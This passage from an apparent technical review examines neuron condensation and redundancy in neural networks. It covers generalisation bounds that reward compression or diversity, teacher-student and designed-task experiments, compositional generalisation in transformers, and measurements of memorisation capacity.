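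Their experiments isolate the effect of the penalty more cleanly than most work on condensation does. They trained a tanh network without dropout for 200,000 steps, until it fitted the data with scattered neurons. Then they continued training in two ways, once with dropout and once with the penalty added to the loss, without any randomness. The neurons condensed in both runs, so the sum-of-squares penalty is enough to cause condensation without the randomness of dropout.

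Dropout had a similar effect in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where layers needed fewer distinct directions to represent their neurons' weights. Dropout also helped a 1,000-neuron tanh network learn from a two-neuron teacher with six parameters. The network generalised well with dropout once it had more than six examples, but badly without it.

### Too few directions

Condensation can also prevent a network from fitting its data. Bantzis and colleagues mention that groups of neurons sometimes fail to split when they should, and cite Boursier and Flammarion's *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2025). That paper gives an example with three training points, in which an overparameterised ReLU network with very small initial weights ends up at a point where the gradient is zero but the training loss is not.

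A hand calculation with three other points shows how this can happen. The inputs are −½, 0 and ½, and the targets are 2, 1 and 2. With the bias as a second weight, each input becomes a vector $(x,1)$, and any two of these vectors have a positive dot product. If a neuron has a positive output weight and is active on one of the examples, its first corrections raise its total input on all three, so it soon becomes active on all of them. If its output weight is negative, the corrections lower its total input until it is inactive on all three. This happens while the network's output is still close to zero, provided the initial weights are small enough and the output weights keep their signs.

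Every active neuron is then on the straight part of ReLU for all three examples, so the layer can only produce a straight line. The best straight line is the constant 5/3. Its errors are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which make every neuron's gradient zero, so training stops. Yet $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ fits the data exactly with two neurons. A layer of a thousand neurons would fail in the same way, because the failure comes from the neurons' directions. Larger initial weights can avoid this failure, because some neurons then still point in other directions when the errors begin to change.

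A task can also require many different neurons at the start of training even though a few can represent the solution. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, studied this for sparse parity, where each of $D$ inputs is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of $k$ of them. About $k$ tanh neurons are enough to compute the label once the relevant inputs are known. But for training to find those inputs, approximating the neurons' initial outputs must require about $D^{k-1}\tau^2$ independent directions, up to logarithmic factors, where $\tau$ is the size of the gradient noise. This count ignores the signs of the input weights, which make no difference to parity. When $k = 3$, doubling $D$ at the same noise level requires about four times as many directions.

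With fewer directions, the useful part of the gradient is too small to distinguish from the noise. More data can make up for this by reducing $\tau$. The result holds for training methods that leave the input weights unchanged when the measured gradient is zero. It concerns the initial weights, so it is not a reason to avoid condensation after the network has found the relevant inputs.

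## Generalisation bounds: one line rewards compression, another rewards diversity

Similar neurons make a network simpler, but a simpler network can do well or badly on new data. Learning theory connects the two through generalisation bounds, which are theorems of the form

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\text{complexity term}.$$

A generalisation bound holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples. Its complexity term is an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. In one line of research this limit is lower for networks that a smaller network could replace, and in another it is lower for networks whose neurons differ.

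### Counting classifiers and fitting coin flips

The simplest bound concerns a finite list of $N$ classifiers, drawn up before anyone sees the data. For a single classifier, the chance that the error rate on $n$ training examples understates the true rate by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For the whole list, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that chance equal to $\delta$ gives

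$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the gap is at most 3 percentage points. With a trillion classifiers it is at most 4, because the bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm.

Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class $\mathcal F$, for which theorists often use the Rademacher complexity instead:

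$$\hat R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each set of random signs, the formula takes the function in the class that matches them best, then averages the quality of that match over many sets. If the functions output only +1 and −1, a class containing a single function scores 0, and a class that can reproduce every possible set of signs scores 1. When a class can fit random signs that well, a good fit to real labels is no evidence that the function will predict new data well.

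Large networks can fit random labels. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photos with shuffled labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.86% on the validation images, which is about chance for ten classes. With the correct labels, the same architecture reached 100% and 77.22%. A complexity term based on everything the architecture can represent is the same in both cases and cannot explain the difference, so a useful bound has to depend on something about the trained network.

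### Borrowing the bound of a smaller network

Arora and colleagues use the fact that a trained network $f$ may be close to a network $g$ with far fewer parameters. Suppose $g$ has $q$ parameters, each with $r$ possible values. There are only $r^q$ such networks, so the finite-list argument applies, and

$$\text{test error of }g\;\le\;\text{training margin error of }f+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q\log r}{n}}\Big).$$

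The margin error also counts a correct answer as an error when the right class wins by less than a chosen margin. This allows for the small differences between the outputs of $f$ and $g$.

Exact copies are the ideal case. A one-hidden-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons has 79,510 parameters. If its neurons form five groups of duplicates, merging each group leaves 3,985. With 256 possible values per parameter, 60,000 images and $\delta=0.01$, the finite-list formula bounds the gap at 43 percentage points for the merged network, compared with 192 for a network of 100 distinct neurons. The 192-point bound is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%. The 43-point bound is informative, but still far above the few points seen in practice. The number of groups becomes known only after training, but allowing for any number from 1 to 100 adds only $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to a total of about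 22,000 in the formula.

Real networks rarely contain exact copies, so Arora and colleagues compress them differently. They fix a set of random matrices before training and replace each layer's weight matrix with its products with those matrices, which takes far fewer numbers. The resulting errors resemble random noise. In a trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, noise injected at one layer faded quickly in the layers above it, so the compression could be coarse. Their count of the parameters that remain necessary, for seven of the layers, is as follows:

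| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The late layers shrink to a few percent of their size, while two of the early ones end up larger. The seven effective parameter counts sum to 4.2 million, mostly because of layer 6, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the complexity term is well above 1 even without the constants and depth factors that Arora and colleagues leave out. The bound is still many orders of magnitude smaller than the earlier ones they compare it with, the best of which was about $10^{15}$. It also kept falling after the training error had almost reached zero, while the test error was still improving.

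A layer is compressible here when its inputs line up with a few strong directions of its weight matrix. Duplicate neurons produce such directions, but so do distinct neurons that are weighted sums of a few others, so a small effective count does not measure how many neurons are duplicates.

The theorem has a gap of its own, in that it covers $g$ and not $f$. The two networks agree on the training examples and could disagree elsewhere. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, closed this gap by splitting the generalisation gap of $f$ into two parts. One is the generalisation gap of $g$, which is small because $g$ is small. The other is the amount by which the two gaps differ. Because $f$ and $g$ are close on the training data, their difference belongs to a restricted set of functions with small outputs, and such a set has little capacity to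 fit coin flips. In simplified form, the result is

$$\text{test error of }f\;\le\;\text{training error of }f+O\Big(R(\mathcal G)+\frac{\|f-g\|_n}{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $R(\mathcal G)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the small networks and $\|f-g\|_n$ is the typical difference between the two outputs on the training data. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.1 adds 0.001 to the bound.

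This form hides a condition. $f$ must come from a class, chosen before the data, that is itself restricted. If the class contains every network of the architecture, the full parameter count returns. Suzuki and colleagues therefore assume redundancy from the start. The singular values of each weight matrix must fall off at least as fast as $j^{-\alpha}$, where $j$ is their rank in order of size, and the eigenvalues of the neurons' covariance matrix at least as fast as $j^{-\beta}$. For very fast decay, and leaving out factors for depth, the complexity term approaches

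$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}+\frac{\text{total number of neurons}}{n}.$$

A parameter-counting bound grows in proportion to the width, because it takes the square root of the number of parameters, which grows with the square of the width. In this theorem's bound, 1,000 neurons and 50,000 examples contribute only 0.02, but the second part still rises with width. The theorem can explain why additional neurons do little harm if they are redundant, but not why test error falls as networks widen.

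Suzuki and colleagues illustrate their bound's advantage over norm-based bounds, which depend on the size of the weights, with a layer in which every weight is $1/m$. All $m$ neurons in that layer are identical, so it computes a single feature at any width, yet two standard norm-based bounds grow as $\sqrt m$ and as $m$. Norm-based bounds can be better when the weights are small but the neurons share little.

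### How many examples the target needs

*Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the "optimistic estimate" as the smallest number of examples from which a network could recover a target function if training started close to the most favourable weights that compute it.

Close to such weights, as in the lazy regime, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output. Recovering the target then takes as many examples as there are linearly independent features. A tanh neuron with output weight $a$, input weights $w$ and $d$ inputs contributes $d+1$ of them:

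$$\tanh(w\cdot x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a\,\tanh'(w\cdot x)\,x_j\quad\text{for }j=1,\dots,d .$$

An exact copy contributes the same functions again, up to a constant factor, and so adds nothing. For a target with effective width $k$, the required number is

$$k(d+1),$$

whatever the width of the network.

Suppose a three-neuron network with ten inputs generates the labels, and a network with 1,000 neurons and 11,000 parameters learns them. If the 997 surplus neurons are all copies of the three, 33 examples are enough. If they instead keep their own directions and have output weights of zero, the network computes the same function, but the number of examples required rises to 1,030. This is because each surplus neuron now contributes one new feature, since a small change to its output weight would add its direction to the output. Among networks that compute the same function, those whose surplus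 neurons are copies therefore need far fewer examples to learn it.

The formula also fits the earlier dropout experiment with a two-neuron teacher. If the bias counts as a second input, the formula gives $2\times3=6$, and that network generalised well once it had more than six examples.

Zhang and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this performance in practice. They could test the estimate exactly in matrix completion, a simpler problem in which a product of two matrices has to reproduce a partly hidden one. By the estimate, 7 of the 16 entries should be enough to recover a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 1. Gradient descent did recover it from 7 when the initial values were small, but needed many more when they were large. The estimate also assumes labels without noise and a target that a narrow network can represent exactly. For photographs, nobody knows $k$, and it may be larger than the width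 of any network in use. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the formula that designers should "feel free to add neurons", but that advice is safe only if training finds the condensed solutions. The formula $k(d+1)$ gives the minimum number of examples needed and, unlike a generalisation bound, puts no upper limit on the error.

### Counting networks up to symmetry

Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 distinct neurons has $100!$ equivalent arrangements. Counting these as one function might tighten the classical bounds. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) calculated the exact effect in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*.

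The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. Its logarithm plays the part of $\ln N$ in the finite-list bound. A grid over $S$ bounded parameters gives a covering number of about $\varepsilon^{-S}$. Deng and colleagues reduce this to

$$\frac{C}{G}\,\varepsilon^{-(S-H)} ,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, $H$ is the number of hidden neurons and $G$ is the number of ways to reorder them. The exponent falls by one per neuron because a ReLU neuron's input weights can grow by any positive factor if its output weights shrink by the same factor.

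For 100 neurons, $\ln(100!)\approx364$. How much that is worth depends on the parameter term. With 784 inputs, one output and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and leaving $C$ aside:

| Logarithm of the covering number | 784 inputs | 1 input |
|---|---|---|
| No symmetries | 361,971 | 1,386 |
| After scaling | 361,511 | 926 |
| After scaling and reordering | 361,147 | 562 |

Together, the two symmetries save 0.2% with image-sized inputs and more than half with a single input. Deng and colleagues call these savings lower-order corrections for wide networks. They also prove a matching lower bound for networks with one hidden layer, so counting the same class more carefully could not save substantially more.

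Duplicate neurons play no part in this result. Output weight can move between two duplicate neurons without changing the function, but only at weights where the neurons are duplicates. Deng and colleagues proved that scaling and reordering are the only sufficiently smooth transformations that preserve the function everywhere in weight space. Their covering number includes every network with 100 different neurons, and condensed networks are a negligible fraction of these. Training may well produce condensed networks, but a bound for the whole class cannot reflect that.

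### A complexity for each trained network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, assign each trained network its own complexity, which they call the Riemannian Dimension. Up to constants, logarithms and some simplifications, their bound is

$$\text{gap}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{\ell}(m_\ell+m_{\ell-1})\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}^{(\ell-1)}} .$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$, and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^{(\ell-1)}$ is the number of directions in which the outputs of the layer below vary noticeably, allowing for how much later layers could amplify them. Adding exact copies of neurons increases the width but not the number of distinct directions, so the term grows in proportion to the width rather than its square.

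Li and Xu trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 neurons each, and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096 each. The fourth column below sums their counts over those seven layers.

| Width of the seven layers | Riemannian Dimension (millions) | Directions in the second hidden layer | Directions in the seven layers | Gap (percentage points) |
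|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.3 | 2,048 | 161 | 2.05 |
| 128 | 61.0 | 2,045 | 223 | 1.87 |
| 256 | 55.9 | 2,037 | 205 | 1.91 |
| 512 | 53.2 | 2,019 | 192 | 1.86 |
| 1,024 | 52.7 | 1,925 | 179 | 2.15 |
| 2,048 | 49.7 | 1,460 | 175 | 1.60 |
| 4,096 | 48.0 | 1,009 | 147 | 2.10 |

As the number of parameters grew from 6 million to 115 million, the Riemannian Dimension fell by a quarter. The seven layers grew from 448 neurons to 28,672 in total but used no more directions at the end than at the start, which is strong evidence that most of the added neurons were redundant in the linear sense. Almost all of the fall in the total number of directions came from the second hidden layer, whose width never changed.

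Across the seven widths, the measured gap has a rank correlation of −0.07 with the Riemannian Dimension, so the fall in complexity does not explain generalisation in this experiment. The bound is also far too large. With 60,000 training images, $\sqrt{48{,}000{,}000/60{,}000}\approx28$, compared with a measured gap of 0.02. The measure tracked the gap better on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, where Li and Xu varied depth instead of width. From 20 to 110 layers, the Riemannian Dimension fell from 8.8 to 2.6 million (with a rise at 32 layers) and the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points.

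The unconditional version of the theorem depends on how the neurons behave on the whole population of possible inputs, which nobody can observe. The complexity can be computed from training data alone only if the sample reveals the same directions as the population does, and Li and Xu leave verifying this condition as an open problem.

### Bounds that fall as neurons spread out

The case for diversity goes back to *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* (Xie, Deng and Xing, 2015), which splits the test error of a trained network into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best network in the permitted class. The estimation error is the additional error from using a finite training set to choose a network. The permitted class consists of networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, in which the angle between any two neurons' input weight vectors is, with high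 probability, at least $\theta$.

Suppose inputs have length at most $B_x$, each neuron's input weights have length at most $B_w$, and the vector of all output weights has length at most $B_a$. For ReLU, with targets no larger than $B_y$, the bound is

$$\text{estimation error}\le 16\,(\sqrt J+B_y)\,B_xB_wB_a\sqrt{\frac mn}+(\sqrt J+B_y)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

$$J=B_x^2B_w^2B_a^2\big((m-1)\cos\theta+1\big).$$

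The angle appears only in $J$, and $\sqrt J$ caps the size of the network's output. The cap is higher for parallel neurons because an input can line up with 100 of them at once and produce a large total, which is impossible with 100 perpendicular neurons. The angle does not appear in the part of the proof that measures how well the networks fit random labels.

If every $B$ is 1, with 100 neurons, a million examples and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 2.15 for an angle of 0°, 1.51 for 60° and 0.33 for 90°. For comparison, a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of at most 1 when the targets are between −1 and 1. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 3.3 even for perpendicular neurons.

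Copies look bad in this comparison because it holds the length of the output weight vector fixed. One hundred copies with output weights of 0.1 have a vector of length 1, but together they act like a single neuron with output weight 10. For the copies to act like a single neuron with output weight 1, each needs a weight of only 0.01, which gives a vector of length 0.1. With that shorter vector and no restriction on angles, the bound for 100 neurons is 0.045. This equals the bound for the single neuron and is about a seventh of the bound for 100 perpendicular neurons with a vector of length 1. In the theory of Xie, Deng and Xing, splitting one neuron into copies therefore does not change the bound if the function stays the same.

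Spreading the neurons also has a drawback. Requiring larger angles excludes some networks, so the best remaining one can only be as good or worse, and Xie, Deng and Xing conclude that some intermediate angle is best. The excluded networks include those with the useful near-copies described earlier, whose output weights are large and opposite. The angle is also a crude measure for ReLU because it ignores sign, so neurons with weights $w$ and $-w$ count as identical even though they are never active on the same input.

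Two later proposals measure diversity on the neurons' outputs. *WLD-Reg* (2023) adds a training term that encourages neurons within a layer to activate differently, on the reasoning that they will then learn distinct patterns. Zhang, Hou and colleagues started from a bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the information a layer's outputs and the labels jointly carry about the later weights. They split that information into five terms and used two in their penalty, which is the information the neurons share overall minus the information they share within each class. Reducing the penalty lowers the bound if the other three terms stay the same.

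Those terms change when a neuron is copied. Suppose one neuron reveals a two-class label completely and the classes are equally common. Adding an exact copy raises the penalty from 0 to 1 bit. But one of the dropped terms subtracts each neuron's own information about the label, and it now subtracts 1 bit more, which cancels the increase. In general, the two terms of the penalty and the two dropped terms that concern the label add up to the uncertainty about the label that remains once the whole layer is known. Copying a neuron never changes this sum. The penalty may still be useful in training, but the bound gives no reason to avoid duplicates.

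### Diversity as a condition for fitting the data

Xie, Liang and Song (2016), in *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions*, use diversity for another purpose, which is to show that training cannot get stuck at a high loss. They study one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with output weights of +1 or −1. The gradient with respect to all the input weights is a matrix product,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=D\,r ,$$

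where $r$ lists the errors on the $n$ examples, each divided by $n$. The matrix $D$ has one column per example and one block of $d$ rows per neuron, containing the example's input if the neuron is active on it and zeros otherwise. It follows that

$$\|r\|\le\frac{1}{s_{\min}(D)}\Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\Big\| ,$$

with $s_{\min}(D)$ the smallest singular value. If that value is well above zero, a small gradient implies small errors.

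Duplicate neurons break this guarantee because they repeat rows of $D$. With ten inputs and five groups of duplicates, $D$ has rank at most 50. For 1,000 examples, its smallest singular value is then zero, and the gradient can be zero even when the errors are large. The same failure occurs in the three-point example at the end of the previous section. Every active neuron was active on all three examples, so $D$ had rank 2, and training could stop before reaching an exact fit. The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a condensed network can still fit its data exactly.

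Xie, Liang and Song measure diversity by how evenly the neurons' directions cover the sphere. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and with enough neurons and input dimensions, they proved that the training loss is at most a constant times the squared gradient for almost every setting of the weights. The bound on test error is the same expression plus

$$c\,(C_W+Y)^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

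where $c$ is a constant, $C_W$ limits the summed lengths of the weight vectors and $Y$ limits the targets. Diversity does not appear in this added term. It lowers the bound on test error only by lowering the bound on training error, so for two networks that both fit their data exactly, it makes no difference.

They suggest that random initial weights start out diverse and remain diverse during training. That is plausible in the lazy regime, but it does not hold in networks that condense.

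### Where the two lines conflict

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparisons that hold different things fixed.

| Result | Held fixed | Effect of exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Training margin error | Lower the bound, because fewer parameters suffice |
| Zhang and colleagues (optimistic estimate) | Target function, ideal starting weights | Make surplus width free |
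| Deng and colleagues | Architecture, largest permitted weight | None |
| Li and Xu | The trained network's features and norms | Add width but no directions |
| Xie, Deng and Xing | Width and lengths of the weight vectors | Raise the bound, but not if the function is fixed |
| Xie, Liang and Song | Size of the gradient | Can remove the guarantee of low training error |

The two bounds still conflict in one case. Take two networks, each with 100 neurons, zero training error and output weight vectors of the same length. The neurons form five groups of duplicates in the first network and are all perpendicular to one another in the second. The bound of Arora and colleagues is lower for the first network, and that of Xie, Deng and Xing is lower for the second. Both theorems can be true because each gives only an upper bound, and the actual error may be far below it. To choose between the networks,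 we would also need lower bounds on their errors, or upper bounds close enough to the errors to rank them reliably. The upper bounds computed above exceed the measured gaps by factors of ten to a thousand or more.

For the same reason, a falling bound is not evidence that whatever lowered it also lowered the test error. A penalty that increases the angles between neurons may also shrink the output weights, slow the fit or change which features the network learns, and any of these could explain a better result. In Li and Xu's experiment on width, the complexity fell by a quarter but the gap did not change.

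## Experiments on designed tasks

Generalisation bounds are too loose to settle whether redundant neurons help or hurt, but researchers can compare networks' errors directly. The comparison is hard to interpret for photographs, because nobody knows how many neurons the task needs. Designed tasks avoid this problem. If a two-neuron network produces the labels, any neurons beyond two are surplus. If the labels are random, researchers know exactly how much information the network must store.

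### Students wider than their teacher

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), a teacher network with $M$ hidden neurons supplied the labels, each with added random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The student network had $K\ge M$ hidden neurons of the same kind. It trained on each random input only once, so it could not memorise individual examples. The error $\epsilon$ is half the mean squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output.

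Goldt and colleagues first fixed every output weight at 1 and trained only the input weights. For an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, and a small learning rate $\eta$, the final error is

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\Big(K-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

Every surplus neuron adds the same amount to the error. With a two-neuron teacher, going from two student neurons to five multiplies the error by 3.6. The surplus neurons cannot become useful copies of a teacher neuron, because a second copy with an output weight of 1 would double that neuron's contribution. They do the least harm when their input weights are near zero, but label noise keeps pushing those weights away from zero.

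Weight decay did not help in any of the experiments with surplus neurons, and the trend was the same when MNIST images replaced random inputs. The exception was training on small, reused datasets, where students with more neurons than the teacher had the lowest error.

Training both layers reversed the trend for the S-shaped networks. In one run with two teacher neurons and five student neurons, two of the five took on roughly the input weights of one teacher neuron, and the other three took on those of the other. Within each group, the output weights added up to about the teacher's output weight. For a single teacher neuron with output weight $v^*$ and a small learning rate, the error is

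$$\epsilon\approx\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2 (v^*)^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K}.$$

If $v^*=1$, a ten-neuron student has a tenth of the error of a one-neuron student, but 16.6 times the error when the output weights are fixed at 1. Both ten-neuron students have nine surplus neurons, so the number of surplus neurons alone does not determine whether they increase the error.

### Why noisy copies can beat one neuron

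Goldt and colleagues describe the wide student as averaging several estimates of each teacher neuron. Averaging is effective when the estimates' errors are independent, but there is no reason to expect that here, because the student neurons all learn from the same examples with the same noisy labels.

In a simplified model, copies can beat a single neuron even without independent errors. Suppose the teacher neuron has output weight 1, copy $i$ has output weight $v_i$ and an error $\delta_i$ in its single input weight, and the $v_i$ sum to 1. If we ignore the curve of the activation function and set the input to 1, the output error is $E=\sum_i v_i\delta_i$. A training step on a label with noise $\zeta$ changes each $\delta_i$ by $-\eta v_i(E-\zeta)$. The output error therefore becomes

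$$E_{\text{new}}=(1-h)E+h\zeta,\qquad h=\eta\sum_i v_i^2 ,$$

and its variance settles where $V=(1-h)^2V+h^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$V=\frac{h}{2-h}\,\sigma^2 .$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a single neuron has $h=0.1$ and $V=0.053\sigma^2$. Five copies with output weights of 0.2 each have a combined $h=0.02$ and $V=0.010\sigma^2$. Even if the copies all make identical errors, those errors are smaller, because a neuron's output weight also scales its training steps. An uneven split of the output weights reduces the variance less. With one weight of 0.8 and four of 0.05, $V=0.034\sigma^2$.

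The formula also applies to the first experiment. If $K$ linear neurons all have output weights of 1, then $h=\eta K$ and the variance grows with width. Half of that variance equals the error Goldt and colleagues derived for linear students.

In this model, the copies have the same effect as a lower learning rate. A single neuron trained at a learning rate of 0.02 would do as well as the five copies, so redundancy helps here only when the learning rate stays the same.

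For ReLU and linear students, the error stayed flat as the width grew when both layers were trained. Goldt and colleagues suggest that these students lack the one-to-one matching with teacher neurons that the averaging solution needs. Another possible reason follows from the simplified model. When the initial weights are small, training keeps a ReLU neuron's input and output weights about equally large. If several copies together replace one neuron, each has smaller input and output weights, but the squares of the output weights add up to the same total at any width, so $h$ does not fall. Consistent with this, the error of linear students did fall with width when their output weights were fixed at $1/K$.

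Even the students with S-shaped activation functions did not always reach the best solution. Large ones could spend a long time on a plateau, with their neurons unevenly distributed among the teacher's neurons.

### Width as a search

Extra neurons can also help before any copies have formed. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2018) uses a task in which each input is a list of pairs whose entries are +1 or −1. The label is positive if at least one pair is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. The network applies each two-weight filter to every pair and keeps that filter's largest ReLU output. Half the filters have a fixed output weight of 1, and the other half have a fixed output weight of −1. Four filters, one for each possible pair, are enough to solve the task.

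A network can fit some training sets without learning the whole rule. Suppose every positive example contains all four kinds of pair, and every negative example contains both $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A network that detects $(1,1)$ but not $(-1,-1)$ can fit these data perfectly, but it will fail on a new example whose only positive pair is $(-1,-1)$. For training sets of this kind, Brutzkus and Globerson proved that a four-filter network reaches zero training error with an incomplete rule in at least about 69% of random starts. A network with at least 240 filters learns the complete rule with a probability above 99%.

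The reason is easiest to see with a single pair as input. Since $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are opposite vectors, each filter with a positive output weight starts out active on exactly one of them, and training turns it towards that one. If there are only two such filters, both start on the same side half the time. The same is true of two filters with negative output weights, so at least one of the four patterns lacks a filter in 75% of starts. With ten filters of each sign, the chance is 0.4%. Filters that start on the same side receive nearly the same corrections, so they end up in tight clusters.

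In an experiment with 12 training examples, four-filter networks reached zero training error in 62 of 100 runs, and the widest networks did so in every run. Average test error fell as width increased, even among runs with zero training error. Restarting a narrow network until it fits the training data would therefore not lower its average test error to that of a wide network, because a network can fit the data perfectly and still miss a pattern.

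The theorem also shows that a wide network can need fewer training examples. If 98% of the examples in each class contain all of that class's possible patterns, a wide network needs at most two training examples to get the error below 0.5% with 95% confidence, while a four-filter network needs at least 129. If the share is 70% or less, the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference.

Because only four kinds of pair exist, the network's VC dimension is at most 15 however many filters it has. The task therefore gives a wide network little opportunity to use its extra filters to fit noise, a possible drawback of width that might appear with photographs.

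Brutzkus and Globerson then looked for the same effect on MNIST. They trained a network with 120 filters of $3\times3$ weights, grouped the filters into four clusters, and used the cluster centres as the filters of a four-filter network, in which they trained only the biases and the final layer. This small network nearly matched the test error of the large one and did better than a four-filter network trained from random weights. The extra filters had been useful for finding good directions, but most of them were unnecessary after training.

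### Composite functions in transformers

The tasks so far need a known number of neurons. Researchers can also build a task from known parts to check whether a network has learned the parts or only the combinations it saw. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used sequences that contain a number followed by two symbols. The symbols a, b, c and d stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, so the answer to "23, a, b" is 29.

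Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of the four symbols, leaving out (c, d) and (d, c). Both c and d appeared in other pairs. A transformer can subtract 10 for either missing pair if it has learned the four operations separately, but it has no basis for an answer if it has learned each pair as a unit.

The initial weights of a layer with $n$ inputs had a standard deviation of $n^{-\gamma}$. As $\gamma$ increased and the initial weights shrank, four outcomes appeared in turn:

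1. The network fits the training data but often fails on new numbers, even with familiar pairs.
2. It handles new numbers with familiar pairs but fails on the two missing pairs, and its answers to (c, d) and (d, c) usually differ.
3. It still fails on the missing pairs but usually gives the same wrong answer for both orders.
4. It handles the missing pairs too.

Stronger weight decay pushed the networks in the same direction as smaller initial weights.

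Zhang, Lin and colleagues blocked the information from the second symbol to find out how the networks reached their answers. The inputs "23, a" and "27, b" both lead to 28 as an intermediate result. In networks with the fourth outcome, inputs that share an intermediate result produced similar outputs under this blocking, which suggests that these networks compute the answer in two steps. The outputs were much less alike in networks that failed on the missing pairs.

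Condensation increased along the same sequence. The rows of the first layer's query matrix formed no clear groups at $\gamma=0.2$, loose groups at 0.5 and a few tight groups at 0.8. For a layer with 100 inputs, these values of $\gamma$ give initial standard deviations of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.025. The matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them, fell from one outcome to the next.

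Xu and colleagues call this a strong correlation between condensation and reasoning ability. Their explanation is that a network biased towards simple solutions will store a few operations instead of many number pairs. That is plausible, but the initial scale also changes other things that could affect the result. The vectors that represent the numbers were scattered at $\gamma=0.2$ and 0.5 but formed a regular arrangement at 0.8. Small query and key weights also make a transformer spread its attention almost evenly at first, and small weights in several layers slow early training. To isolate condensation, an experiment would have to vary how similar the rows are without changing the initial scale.

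Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found a less orderly relationship between initial weight size and accuracy. In this version, eight symbols each stand for a random reordering of 16 items. Training included 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols. Accuracy on the 19 missing pairs was best when the initial weights were close to the usual size, $1/\sqrt n$. All 12 runs reached at least 84% at 1.1 times the usual size, but only 8 of 12 got above 50% at half the usual size. Training had a fixed length, so some of the runs with small initial weights may have needed more time.

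Weight decay mattered more than the initial scale. Without it, accuracy on the missing pairs was at chance at every scale Ali tried. With the same total amount of weight decay, applying it only in the first quarter of training gave 15% accuracy, the same as using none, while applying it only in the second quarter gave 93%. Ali measured condensation with the participation ratio of the singular values of the attention layers' value matrices. This ratio helped distinguish successful from unsuccessful networks, but accuracy did not rise steadily with condensation.

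### How many bits a network can store

A transformer that has learned the four operations stores far less than one that has memorised the answer for every number and pair. To find out how much a network can store at most, researchers train it on data without any rule. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If the trained model assigns probability $p(x)$ to sequence $x$, the number of bits it has stored is

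$$\sum_x\big(704+\log_2p(x)\big).$$

A model that guesses at random has $p(x)=2^{-704}$ and scores zero, and a model that predicts a sequence with certainty scores 704 bits for it. The total score rises with the number of training sequences and then levels off, and its maximum is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 27 million bits, enough for some 38,000 sequences.

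Later papers used the same method on other models and reported different figures:

| Network and data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: small transformers, 16-bit weights, random sequences | 3.51 |
| The same, with 32-bit weights | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues: all weights of a small pretrained transformer, random sequences | 3.95 |
| The same model frozen, with about 37,000 new weights in the feed-forward layers | 3.06 |
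| The same, with about 37,000 new weights in the attention layers | 2.03 |
| Song and Ye: small transformers, random labels for given inputs | 0.785 |

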